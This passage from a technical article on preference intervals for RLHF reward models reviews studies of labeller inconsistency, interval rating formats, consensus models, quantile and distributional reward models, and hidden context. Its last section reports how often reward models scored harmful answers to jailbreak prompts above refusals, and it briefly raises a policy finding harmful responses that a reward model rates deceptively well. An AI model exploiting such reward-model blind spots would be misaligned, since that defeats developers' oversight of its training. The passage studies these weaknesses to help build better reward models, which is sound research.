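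Even the reactor result may not be due to wording alone. One version asks how to raise the reactor's reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some labellers may have thought maximising output was a more legitimate aim. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Their follow-up survey of 15 participants tested two pairs of prompts and found a statistically significant shift for only one.

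A preference interval should treat a shift in one direction differently from scatter in both directions. If users are equally likely to choose either wording of the reactor request, the developer could keep a separate rating for each, since the prompt is known when the model responds. A wide interval covering both would discard that information. For scatter like that for the app, the developer has nothing to condition on, so the scatter could reasonably widen the interval.

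### Changing the labeller's question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether researchers can change how people express preferences without changing what they value. Participants compared short routes in a driving game with fixed rewards: −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. A participant could prefer the route that had collected more reward so far or the one that showed better decisions, and these standards sometimes favour different routes.

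When the researchers displayed the relevant calculation for each route, participants' choices closely followed whichever standard the researchers wanted. Training participants in a standard also worked, although they no longer followed one of the standards when they had to apply it in a new game, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question had a significant effect for only some standards and settings.

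The game's rewards stayed the same throughout, so people's choices changed without any change in the underlying utility. If a developer asked half the labellers one question and half the other, the disagreement between the two halves would reflect the developer's failure to choose a question, and a wide interval would conceal this. The evidence comes from driving routes, and the wording of a question about chatbot responses may have a weaker or stronger effect. But labellers face a similar choice of standard when nobody defines "quality" for them, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study.

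### Failing to notice a swapped choice

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that someone has replaced your choice with the option you rejected. Wu tested for it with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's feedback data. After some choices, Wu showed participants the selected response on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected response instead. Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

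The written justifications make this weaker evidence than it seems that people barely have preferences between responses. In 34.5% of swaps, the justification matched the response that the participant had really chosen. In 21%, it matched the rejected response on the page, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Many participants may therefore have remembered their choice and written about it without reading the page carefully. The justifications that matched the rejected response are better evidence that some preferences are weak, or at least that people will readily invent reasons for them.

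Choice blindness is also different from inconsistency. Wu did not ask participants to repeat their comparisons, so a person who missed all four swaps might still have made the same choices a week later. Normal labelling software records the original choice, so missed swaps would not corrupt a dataset. The experiment does weaken one possible check on labels, which is to ask labellers to explain their choices and trust the choices that come with a specific explanation. Someone who is defending the wrong response can also give a specific explanation.

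Wu separately flipped random labels in the training data to test how unreliable choices affect reward models. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. The average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected responses fell much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

A small gap between Bradley–Terry scores is hard to interpret, because random mistakes and stable disagreement between labellers can produce the same fit. Repeat labels from the same labeller would help distinguish the two, since only random mistakes make labellers contradict themselves.

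### Whether inconsistency justifies a wide interval

Turning each person's inconsistency directly into width can make an interval wide even when the response is not controversial. The greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100 would get an interval of [10, 100], which is wider than B's range of [40, 95], though few people would call the greeting more controversial than B. If the scores were random, they contain no information about the greeting's utility. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33 points on average, whatever the labeller is rating. The width then reflects how attentive the labeller was, and a developer would do better to discard the scores and rely on other people.

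When comparing two responses, a labeller who clicks at random picks each one half the time, and so does an attentive labeller who finds them equally good. Only the attentive labeller's choices are evidence of a tie. The developer can tell the two labellers apart using pairs with an obvious winner, because only the attentive one will reliably choose it.

If a labeller misreads the instructions in the same way every time, their repeat labels will produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no number of repeats can reveal this error. Researchers would have to interview labellers, or test whether some items work differently for different groups.

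Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels could separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected labellers to disagree with one another about both kinds of item, but to contradict their own earlier labels only on ambiguous ones. Two researchers then labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was between 0.02 and 0.47), and their final labels did not predict how often labellers agreed with one another or with themselves. The theory may still be right, since the test relied on unreliable labels, but developers cannot yet use patterns of agreement to tell whether an item is subjective or ambiguous.

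An interval's width is easiest to justify for constructed preferences. One PRISM participant scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. A person could reasonably find the answer balanced at one moment and evasive at another. If that explains the scores, the interval [54, 87] describes how good the answer seems under those two views. More repeats would give a better estimate of the average, but the person would still hold both views.

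A developer still has to decide where to centre the interval. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of PluriHarms labellers rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others. Inconsistency and average harm ratings correlated at −0.65. Removing the less consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These results use a different measure of inconsistency that does not involve repeats. For each labeller and theme (such as self-harm), the researchers divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from a random selection of that labeller's ratings. If two labellers have the same overall spread, one who gives a mild self-harm prompt 20 and a severe one 90 scores as more inconsistent on that theme than one who gives both 90. Labellers may therefore score as more inconsistent because they noticed real differences between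 prompts.

The effect on majority verdicts is also hard to interpret. When the researchers simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of labellers flipped 17 verdicts relative to using everyone, while using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Some verdicts would flip between any two small panels, so the difference between 17 and 11 is more relevant than either number alone.

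Random answers could produce some of the lean towards lower harm, because they pull averages towards the middle of the scale. If one answer in five is a random number from 0 to 100, a labeller whose real rating is 90 will average 82, while a real rating of 10 will rise to 18. But the 14 prompts in the seven pairs have an average rating of about 55, and even a completely random labeller would average 50. If those prompts are typical, random answers explain at most 5 of the 13 points.

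Suppose the more consistent half of labellers give a prompt an average harm rating of 75 and the other half give it 62, for an overall average of 68.5. A developer worried about inconsistency might widen the interval around that average from [58.5, 78.5] to [48.5, 88.5]. If the more consistent half are right, both intervals contain the correct value of 75 but are centred 6.5 points too low. A system that refuses prompts only when the midpoint is above 70 would then wrongly accept this one, however wide the interval.

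Giving the consistent labellers more weight would raise the centre and give stricter people more influence over what the model refuses, but consistency alone does not show that they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such weighting improves reward models. Before moving the centre, a developer would need independent evidence of harm, such as expert assessments of a sample of prompts.

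## Collecting intervals and putting them on one scale

A developer can get a preference interval by asking a labeller for one, or by collecting single ratings and calculating how much they vary. Psychologists face the same choice when they study how much a person's behaviour varies. They usually question people several times a day. At five times a day for two weeks, researchers must pay each participant for 70 occasions. *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024) examines a much cheaper method, in which people state their range once.

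### Why one label per person is not enough

Suppose many people each compare responses A and B once, and 60% choose A. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or each person chooses A 60% of the time. The two populations produce the same data however many people the developer asks.

Collecting a second label from the same people distinguishes the two cases. If labeller $i$ chooses A with probability $p_i$ each time, and these probabilities average 0.6, then by the earlier formula for how often people change their answers, a share of $0.52 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ will repeat their first answer.

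Labellers with firm but opposing preferences always repeat their answers, while labellers who waver do so only 52% of the time. Five wavering labellers would all repeat their answers with probability $0.52^5$, or about 4%, so repeat answers from even a handful of people can rule out the extreme cases.

Two labels per person don't determine the whole distribution of $p_i$. If 68% of people repeat their answer, half the population might choose A 88% of the time and the other half 32% of the time. Alternatively, a third might have firm preferences, some always choosing A and others always B, while everyone else chooses A 60% of the time. A third label per person would distinguish these cases, but doing so reliably would take a few hundred people per pair. For most purposes, a developer should probably stop at two sessions and spend the rest of the budget on more people.

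One label per pair can be enough if the developer assumes something that connects different pairs. For example, if each labeller has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made a mistake. A person who clicks at random produces such a cycle in a quarter of all triples. But people may also produce cycles because they care about different things in different pairs, and only repeating the same pair avoids this ambiguity.

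### A design with repeated labels

Suppose a developer has 200 prompts with four responses each, writes three wordings of every prompt, and wants ten labellers to rate every response in two sessions. Covering every combination takes $200 \times 4 \times 3 \times 10 \times 2 = 48{,}000$ ratings. This design would also work badly, because a labeller who reads the same response under three wordings in one sitting will recognise it.

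Showing each labeller one wording per session is better. The wording changes in half of the repeats, and the developer rotates the wordings across labellers. The unchanged repeats provide the baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. This design needs 16,000 ratings, but some labellers will not return for the second session. Kloft and colleagues lost 27% of their participants over six to eight weeks. At that rate, starting with 14 people per response would leave about ten and bring the total to about 19,200 ratings.

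To keep the work manageable, the developer could split the prompts into ten blocks of 20, so that each of 140 people would rate 80 responses per session. This repeated design would require a modest fraction of the over 120,000 judgements in the HelpSteer3 dataset, although it covers far fewer prompts.

The design measures typical levels of noise well, because it averages over 800 responses, but it is much worse at measuring the width of any one response's interval. If ten labellers' ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 7 to 18. A developer could use 40 labellers per response and a quarter as many responses, but the reward model would then have fewer training examples. Alternatively, the developer could accept noisy width estimates and let the reward model pool information across similar responses.

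### Asking labellers for a range

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, had 40 people answer 63 questions by drawing an ellipse on a scale, with its left and right ends as the bounds. In the easiest task, participants copied the life expectancies of pets from a chart that already showed ranges. The widths they drew had an average correlation of 0.89 with the widths on the chart, so people can use the format.

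A harder task tested whether people can judge a range for themselves. Participants saw five rows of seven marbles, some of them covered, and estimated how many in each row were blue. Rows could contain different numbers of blue marbles, and a correct answer had to span that difference. The widths of the intervals participants drew correlated at 0.75 with the range of logically possible counts. Intervals widened by one marble for each marble of visible difference between rows, but by only about 0.78 of a marble for each covered marble. Ellerby and colleagues interpret this shortfall as overconfidence, which earlier research on confidence intervals had also found.

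That interpretation depends on what participants meant by their ellipses. With six marbles covered in each row and no visible difference between rows, the fitted widths are about 4.7 marbles. The possible counts span 6, but if each covered marble is equally likely to be blue or not, a row has between one and five blue marbles under the covers 97% of the time, a span of 4. The ellipses are therefore too narrow to cover everything possible, but reasonable if participants meant to cover what was likely. The instructions asked for wider ellipses when participants were less certain, but didn't say how much the range should cover. Anyone who collects ranges for AI responses should specify this, for example by asking for bounds that labellers expect to contain nine out of ten of their own future ratings.

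The last part of the study is the closest to judging text. Participants rated how well various words described them, and drew wider ellipses for rare words such as "garrulous" than for common ones, and the widest for invented words. The ellipses captured uncertainty less well when a question had two readings. Asked what happens when a 10% recycling rate "increases by 50%", some people apparently answered 15% and others 60%. Ellipses were about three times as wide as for a rate that "doubles", but the difference was not statistically significant, and the responses suggest that few individuals noticed the ambiguity. People can't report uncertainty they are unaware of, so if each labeller saw only one interpretation of the request to "pretend you are a postgresql server", only a comparison between labellers would reveal the ambiguity.

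### Examples as markers on the scale

Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, try to make ranges more concrete by placing five to seven examples along the scale. To set the lower bound, a labeller moves a handle up from the bottom until they reach an example they can't confidently place below the new item. They then move a second handle down from the top until they reach one they can't confidently place above it. The range between the handles contains everything the labeller can't distinguish from the item. Finished items join the scale as further examples.

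Chen and colleagues first tested the examples alone, using single ratings. Ten people per condition rated how toxic online comments were, how filling pictured food was, or how old a person in a photograph looked. Replacing verbal labels with examples reduced disagreement by about 13% for both toxicity and food. For age it increased disagreement by 61%, probably because everyone already understands years and the ages in the examples were hard to judge. Rating how good a response is seems more like rating toxicity than age, so examples would probably help, but Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the verbal labels as well.

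In another experiment, five people gave a range for each item, and Chen and colleagues compared the results with direct comparisons by other people. They counted a pair as indistinguishable for a labeller if that labeller's ranges for the two items overlapped. This predicted the distribution of direct comparisons slightly better than single ratings did, though single ratings were at a disadvantage because they almost never produce ties. Confidence intervals calculated from the spread of single ratings did worst. Of the pairs that people told apart when comparing them directly, this last method classed 44% as indistinguishable in the toxicity task and 68% in the food task, compared with 22% and 31% for stated ranges. Checking for overlap therefore misses fewer real preferences when it keeps each labeller's ranges separate.

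The widths that labellers stated were almost uncorrelated with disagreement between labellers ($R^2 < 0.01$). Both quantities came from only a few people per item, which weakens any correlation, but a value this low means that they measure different things, so a developer cannot use one person's stated range to estimate how much others will disagree.

They also cost different amounts. The following times are medians per item for a batch of ten, including training on the interface.

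| Method | Toxicity | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One rating | 24 seconds | 31 seconds |
| One range | 59 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Comparisons with all nine other items | 50 seconds | 51 seconds |

Chen and colleagues point out that a range takes 20–48% less time than a rating and a full set of comparisons together. A developer interested in intervals would more naturally compare a range with two ratings from separate sessions, which would take 48 seconds for toxicity and 62 for food. On these figures, neither method is clearly faster. Ranges would probably be faster for long responses, because a labeller would have to reread the response to rate it in a second session.

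### Whether stated widths belong to the item or the person

The *dual-range slider* that Kloft and colleagues tested is simpler than Goldilocks, with two handles and no examples. In their study, 224 people used it to describe how well adjectives such as "sociable" had fitted them over the past year, and again six to eight weeks later. The positions of the ranges agreed closely with answers on an ordinary slider (correlations of at least 0.88), so asking for a range need not lose the point rating. People's general tendency to give wide or narrow ranges was also stable, with correlations between the two occasions of 0.81 for adjectives about extraversion and 0.73 for those about conscientiousness.

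This stability may reflect a habit of placing the handles close together or far apart, rather than real differences in how much people's behaviour varies. People who stated wide ranges for extraversion also did so for conscientiousness, with a correlation of at least 0.94. Such a habit would produce this correlation, but so would some people being more variable in every respect.

Kloft and Heck (2024), in *Discriminant validity of interval response formats*, then collected ranges for 92 items from seven tasks, including forecasts and estimates. They found no strong tendency for the same people to give wide ranges in every task, which is evidence against a universal habit. But Kloft, Siepe and Heck (2025), in *The Interval Consensus Model*, note that widths on the two personality scales were again correlated. Habits may therefore be specific to a type of task. Rating AI responses is a single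 type of task, so a labeller's habit could well affect all of their widths.

None of these experiments compared a person's stated range for an item with their own later ratings of it. Kloft, Snijder and Heck describe a similar comparison as the ideal test, but chose a design that needed fewer resources. With the repeated-label design, the developer could easily run the test on AI responses by asking for a range in the first session and checking how often the second session's rating falls inside it.

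### Separating habits from a shared interval

The Interval Consensus Model estimates one shared interval per item from many people's stated ranges, while correcting for their habits. Its first step replaces the two bounds with a position and a width that can take any value. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a range $[L, U]$ divides it into three pieces with lengths $L$, $U-L$ and $1-U$. The model uses

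$$\text{position} = \sqrt{\tfrac12}\,\ln\frac{L}{1-U}, \qquad \text{width} = \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\ln\frac{U-L}{\sqrt{L\,(1-U)}}.$$

| Stated range (0–100) | Position | Width |
|---|---|---|
| [80, 90] | 1.47 | −0.85 |
| [40, 50] | −0.16 | −1.23 |
| [40, 95] | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The first two ranges both cover 10 points, but the first counts as wider because it is nearer the end of the scale, where there is less room. The first and third have the same position, even though their midpoints are 85 and 67.5, because in both the space below the range is eight times the space above it. Position is therefore a poor substitute for an average rating when ranges are wide.

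If any piece has zero length, its logarithm is infinite. Kloft and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.01 to every piece and rescaling. Slightly different constants did not substantially change their results. The constant could matter more for labellers who often leave both handles at the same point. For example, the interval [70, 70] gets a transformed width of −3.1 with a constant of 0.01 and −5.0 with a constant of 0.001.

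The second step describes how labeller $i$ arrives at a range for item $j$:

$$\text{position}_{ij} = a_i\,(p_j + \varepsilon_{ij}) + b_i, \qquad \text{width}_{ij} = w_j + \eta_{ij} + d_i.$$

Here $p_j$ and $w_j$ are the consensus position and width. A labeller with a high $b_i$ rates every item generously, one with a high $d_i$ gives wide ranges for every item, and one with $a_i$ above 1 exaggerates in both directions. The errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ are smaller for more competent labellers and for items that are easier to judge. Doubling a labeller's competence halves the standard deviation of their errors, which gives their answers four times the weight.

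Bias and low competence produce different patterns of error across items. Suppose the consensus widths of four responses are 0, −1, −2 and −1. A labeller who gives 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5 is always 0.5 too wide, so the model subtracts 0.5 and gives the corrected answers high weight. Another labeller gives 1, −2, −1 and −2, which has the correct average but is 1 too wide or too narrow on every response, so the model gives these answers less weight. With only one response per labeller, bias and low competence would look the same. In practice nobody knows the consensus in advance, so the model uses Bayesian methods to estimate it together with each labeller's bias and competence.

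This procedure cannot detect a bias that all labellers share. If every labeller stated ranges that were 0.5 too narrow, a consensus range that was also 0.5 too narrow would fit the data equally well. The model therefore sets the average bias to zero, so any general overconfidence makes the consensus range too narrow.

Kloft and colleagues simulated data for 10 to 200 people and 5 to 40 items. Their model recovered the consensus better than simple means or medians in all 16 combinations, although the simulated data came from the model itself. Going from 10 people to 50 roughly halved the error. Estimating people's competence takes more items, and the researchers recommend at least 20.

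In a real dataset, 209 people, mostly psychology students, gave the range of probabilities covered by 16 expressions such as "seldom". The model correctly put "always" and "never" close to the ends of the scale, while careless answers pulled the median ranges towards the middle. For "fifty-fifty chance", the model and the medians both gave a narrow range around 50%.

The model assumes that every item has a roughly agreed meaning, as these expressions do, but response B has none. Suppose the three labellers state ranges of [85, 95], [88, 92] and [40, 44] for it. With equal weights and no biases, averaging their positions and widths and converting back gives a consensus of about [78, 85], which overlaps nobody's range. The consensus is also narrow, because its width depends on the widths of the stated ranges and not on the distance between them. With more items, the model might instead rate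 labeller 3 as incompetent and move the consensus towards the other two. A consistent minority taste would then count as error, as it does in the rationality scores of Liu, Lu and Sun.

Kloft and colleagues suggest extending the model to several groups, each with its own consensus. A developer could also use only the part of the model that corrects for habits. They would estimate $a_i$, $b_i$ and $d_i$ from many responses, remove their effects from each labeller's ranges, and keep the corrected ranges separate. This would put the labellers on a common scale without forcing them to agree. The correction would be wrong if a labeller's tastes made them dislike most of the sampled responses, since the model would treat that dislike as a strict standard.

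### Comparing responses to different prompts

After putting labellers on one scale, we still have to do the same for prompts. Adding the same number to every reward does not change a Bradley–Terry fit. When labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, we can add a different constant $c(x)$ to the rewards under each prompt $x$ without changing the fit, so the comparisons don't show whether one prompt's responses are better than another's. Suppose a second prompt has two responses, G and H, and G wins five of six comparisons. Setting H to zero gives G a reward of 1.61, the same as A's. But rewards of −1.39 for G and −3 for H fit the labels equally well, and would put G below C.

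The same applies to both ends of an interval. The constant moves [l, u] to [l + c, u + c], so its width and its overlap with other intervals under the same prompt are unchanged. (Whether a unit of width means the same thing everywhere is a separate problem, which arises when training the reward model.)

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt is harmless for many uses. It doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. In the policy objective, it multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor, $e^{\beta c(x)}$, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The constant matters when a developer sets one threshold for all prompts, such as sending a conversation to a human if the lower bound is below zero, or looks for the prompts on which the model does worst.

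A trained reward model outputs some level for each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine that level. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison, so its weight is arbitrary. Liu, Lu and Sun can give confidence intervals for single rewards because they assume the reward is a sum of features with no separate constant for each prompt. The zero point that Ouyang and colleagues chose fixes one constant for the whole dataset but does not determine the differences in level between prompts.

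Ratings are the simplest remedy. If labellers rate C at 55 and H at 30, the developer can choose the constants to match. This works only if labellers keep the same standard across prompts, and someone who sees four poor responses together may give the least bad one a high score. A developer could test for this by showing some responses once alongside better alternatives and once alongside worse ones, and checking whether their ratings change.

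Examples with known positions should make the standard more stable, provided they come from other prompts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people can sensibly compare some items only if they share a context, as with two summaries of the same article. They suggest showing labellers only examples from the same context. This would make the task easier but bring back the free constant, because each context would again have its own scale.

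The third option is to ask directly which of two responses to different prompts serves its own user better. Connecting 200 prompts this way takes at least 199 links between pairs of prompts, and the arrangement of the links strongly affects precision. With 20 comparisons per link, or 3,980 in total, the estimated difference between two linked responses of similar quality has a standard error of about 0.45. If the links form a chain, the errors accumulate, and the comparison between the first prompt and the last has a standard error of about 6.3. That is too imprecise to be useful, since a lead of 3 is already enough to win 95% of comparisons. If every link instead goes to the same reference prompt, the standard error between any two of the other prompts is about 0.63.

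Labellers may find comparisons across prompts strange. Whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof is hard to say, and some labellers will answer at random or judge which prompt is more important. Ratings with shared examples look like the better default, with a few hundred cross-prompt comparisons as a check. The repeated-label design needs shared examples anyway, because its ten blocks differ in both labellers and prompts.

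### Ties and slight preferences

Ranges and repeated labels are expensive to collect, so it is useful to know how much a developer can learn from an extra answer option. Labellers for many preference datasets can already answer "about the same", "slightly better" or "much better", as on HelpSteer3's seven-point scale.

Suppose a labeller's impression of A's lead over B is the true lead plus random noise, as the Bradley–Terry model implies. With two buttons, the labeller reports only which response seems better. With a third button for ties, the labeller can also report that the impression is close to zero. When the two responses are equally good, the tie button adds at most 19% to the statistical information about the lead, and this maximum is reached when a third of labellers press each button. Even if labellers could report their impressions exactly, the gain over two buttons would be 33%.

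Grades are far more useful when one response is clearly better. At a lead of 3, nearly everyone chooses the same response, so another forced choice adds little information. If labellers say "much better" when their impression exceeds 3, about half will use that label at this lead, and each label will carry more than five times as much information as a forced choice. This would help with pairs such as A and E, where all labellers prefer A and a forced choice can't show by how much.

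These calculations assume that the developer knows where the labellers draw the line between grades. A cruder approach is to assign numbers to the grades, for example by counting "slightly better" as three-quarters of a win. If everyone says that A is slightly better than E, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of 1.10. Counting it as 60% of a win gives a lead of 0.41. The ranking is the same, but the developer has chosen the size of the gap, and therefore how easily two intervals of a given width will overlap. Lambert reports that the Llama team saw diminishing gains from using preference strength, which suggests that such choices may not matter much for ordinary reward models. They matter more for intervals, which are only meaningful relative to the gaps between responses.

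Grades also give some information about spread, which Zhang and colleagues' model uses, but they don't show whether the variation is within labellers or between them. People who strongly prefer A on Monday and B on Tuesday produce the same labels as people who firmly disagree with each other, so a tie button can't replace a second session. It can help decide where to pay for one, because a pair with many ties has little variation to explain.

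Labellers differ in how they use buttons, just as they do with sliders. One may press "about the same" for any difference that wouldn't affect the user, and another only for near-identical texts. If pairs are assigned at random, a developer can estimate each person's threshold from how often they declare ties. After 50 pairs, the margin of error on a labeller's tie rate is still about 13 percentage points. For labellers who have judged only a few pairs, the developer is better off starting with an average threshold and adjusting it as more labels arrive.

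## Learning an interval-valued reward model

Labellers can rate only a small fraction of the responses a policy will produce, so a developer needs a model that predicts intervals for the rest. An *interval-valued reward model* takes the same input as an ordinary reward model, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, but it has two final layers that each output one number.

If the layers output the two bounds directly, the lower bound can end up above the upper one. To prevent this, the first layer can output the lower bound, and the second can output any number $b$, which the model converts into a positive width:

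$$l(x,y) = a(x,y), \qquad u(x,y) = a(x,y) + \ln\big(1+e^{b(x,y)}\big).$$

The added term is close to zero when $b$ is well below zero and close to $b$ when $b$ is large. Outputs of 40 and 55 therefore give response B's range of [40, 95].

This architecture works with any meaning a preference interval can have. The labels and the loss determine which one the model learns.

### Training on stated ranges

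If labellers state a range $[L, U]$ for each response, the developer can penalise the squared error at both ends of the predicted interval $[l, u]$, $(l-L)^2 + (u-U)^2$. A predicted interval that is 5 points too high then receives the same penalty as one that extends 5 points too far in each direction.

With squared error, the model learns the average of the labellers' lower bounds and the average of their upper bounds. If three labellers stated [85, 95], [88, 92] and [40, 44] for B, it would learn to output [71, 77], which overlaps nobody's range. The width of 6 is the average of the three stated widths, so it describes how unsure a typical labeller is about B but leaves out the disagreement between labellers. This method therefore suits a single labeller, or a group that mostly agrees. The developer could instead use the lowest and highest ratings of each response as targets, but then the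 model would learn wider intervals for responses that more people had rated.

### Training on individual ratings

*Quantile regression* learns a bound that a chosen share of ratings falls below. For a rating $v$, a predicted bound $q$ and a share $\tau$, the *pinball loss* is

$$\rho_\tau(v,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(v-q) & \text{if } v \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-v) & \text{if } v < q.\end{cases}$$

For a lower bound at the 10th percentile, $\tau$ is 0.1. A rating one point below the bound then costs nine times as much as a rating one point above it. B's six ratings are 40, 44, 85, 90, 90 and 95, and they give these total losses:

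| Candidate bound | Loss from ratings below it | Loss from ratings above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 40 | 0 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 44 | 3.6 | 18.4 | 22.0 |
| 74 | 57.6 | 6.4 | 64.0 |

The best lower bound is 40. If we raise it by one point, the loss from the rating of 40 grows by 0.9 and the total loss from the other five ratings shrinks by 0.5. In general, the two effects balance where a share $\tau$ of the ratings lies below the bound. With $\tau = 0.9$, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 95.

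The resulting interval, [40, 95], runs from the lowest rating to the highest because six ratings are too few to give a better estimate of the 10th and 90th percentiles. With 100 ratings, about ten would fall below the lower bound and about ten above the upper bound. A network can also learn from ratings of similar responses, since it has to produce similar outputs for similar features.

The loss treats repeated ratings by one labeller like ratings by different people. If labeller 3 rated B twenty times, the model would predict that most people dislike B. A developer who wants the interval to show variation across people should first average each labeller's ratings across sessions, or give less weight to each rating from a labeller who has supplied many.

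Dorka (2024) applied this method to reward models in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*. The model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate linear layer for each quantile. A second network reads only the prompt and gives each attribute a weight $g_m$. The final quantiles are weighted sums:

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_m g_m\,Q_m(\tau).$$

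RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. Dorka's model scored 91.2 on it, while a Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM, which also combines attributes but predicts one number for each, scored 90.8. Most of the improvement over the Bradley–Terry model therefore probably comes from the attribute ratings and how the model combines them. RewardBench uses only a point estimate, so it does not test whether the predicted quantiles are accurate.

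Adding quantiles across attributes can hide a conflict between them. Suppose everyone rates a response 90 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal. Every quantile of the weighted sum is then 50, so the interval has zero width. That is reasonable if each user cares about both attributes equally. But if half of users care only about helpfulness and the other half only about harmlessness, their utilities are 90 and 10, and the interval should be wide.

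### Fitting a spread to comparisons

Most preference datasets contain comparisons instead of ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed how to learn a spread from these in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In the simpler of their two models, the utility of response $y$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(y)$. If the utilities of two responses are independent, their difference is also normal, with a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. The chance that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ is the chance that the difference is positive:

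$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the choice the labeller made. If $\mu(y)$ is 1 higher than $\mu(y')$, the probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. An interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile is $\mu \pm 1.28\,\sigma$.

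Their other model is *categorical*. It divides the utility scale into evenly spaced values and predicts a probability for each one, so it can represent opinions that split into two groups. Suppose B has a one-third chance of being worth 40 and a two-thirds chance of being worth 90, while A is always worth 70 and C is always worth 55. The model then predicts that B beats A two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time and A always beats C, which exactly matches the invented comparisons. Normal distributions with finite means and nonzero spreads cannot match them exactly, because A wins all six comparisons with C.

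### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed these models to deal with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a label but is not part of the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is hidden context in most datasets. Other examples are the day of the week, if it affects people's moods, and whether labellers were told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness, if the developer mixes the two kinds of label.

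They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. This follows because each response's expected wins under the fitted model must equal its actual wins. A response with a higher reward is expected to do better against every opponent, so if developers compare all pairs equally often, it must also have more actual wins. In the invented comparisons, A and B each won 8 out of 12, so they received equal rewards.

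Under Borda count, the ranking of two responses can depend on which other responses the developer includes. Suppose we add response E, which every labeller rates 2 points below A in every session. A now has 14 wins out of 18 and B has 12, so A gets the higher reward. If we instead add a copy of B that everyone rates 2 points lower, B has 14 wins and A has 10, so B gets the higher reward. The labellers' ratings of A and B are the same in both cases. A policy that produces many variants of one response could cause this by accident.

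Labellers can also gain by misreporting. Labeller 1 ranks B first, A second and C third. If labeller 1 falsely put A last in both sessions, A would have two fewer wins and B would be alone at the top.

Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 to the one student in five who needs it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 3.2, but a response that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons against one that leaves it out. Regression on ratings would recover the positive average if the students' ratings reflected what the information was worth to them.

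The researchers also identified conditions under which the problem disappears. Bradley–Terry ranks responses by their average utility if the random part of utility is independent and has the same distribution for every response, and if small differences are possible. These conditions fail when some responses are controversial and others are not, which is when a developer would want intervals.

### The jailbreak experiment

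Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on the Anthropic feedback data, in which labellers judged half the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They removed the record of which criterion applied to each pair. They used jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with labellers about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

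| Model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

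Both new models failed more often than Bradley–Terry until the researchers scored responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted utilities. A helpful answer to a harmful request had a high mean predicted utility but a large spread, so its 1st percentile could be lower than that of a refusal.

The conflict in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, which probably makes it easier to detect than disagreement among people given the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model, for example, identified contested pairs only a little better than chance. Because this experiment involved scoring existing responses without training a policy, it also does not show whether a policy could find harmful responses with a deceptively high 1st percentile.

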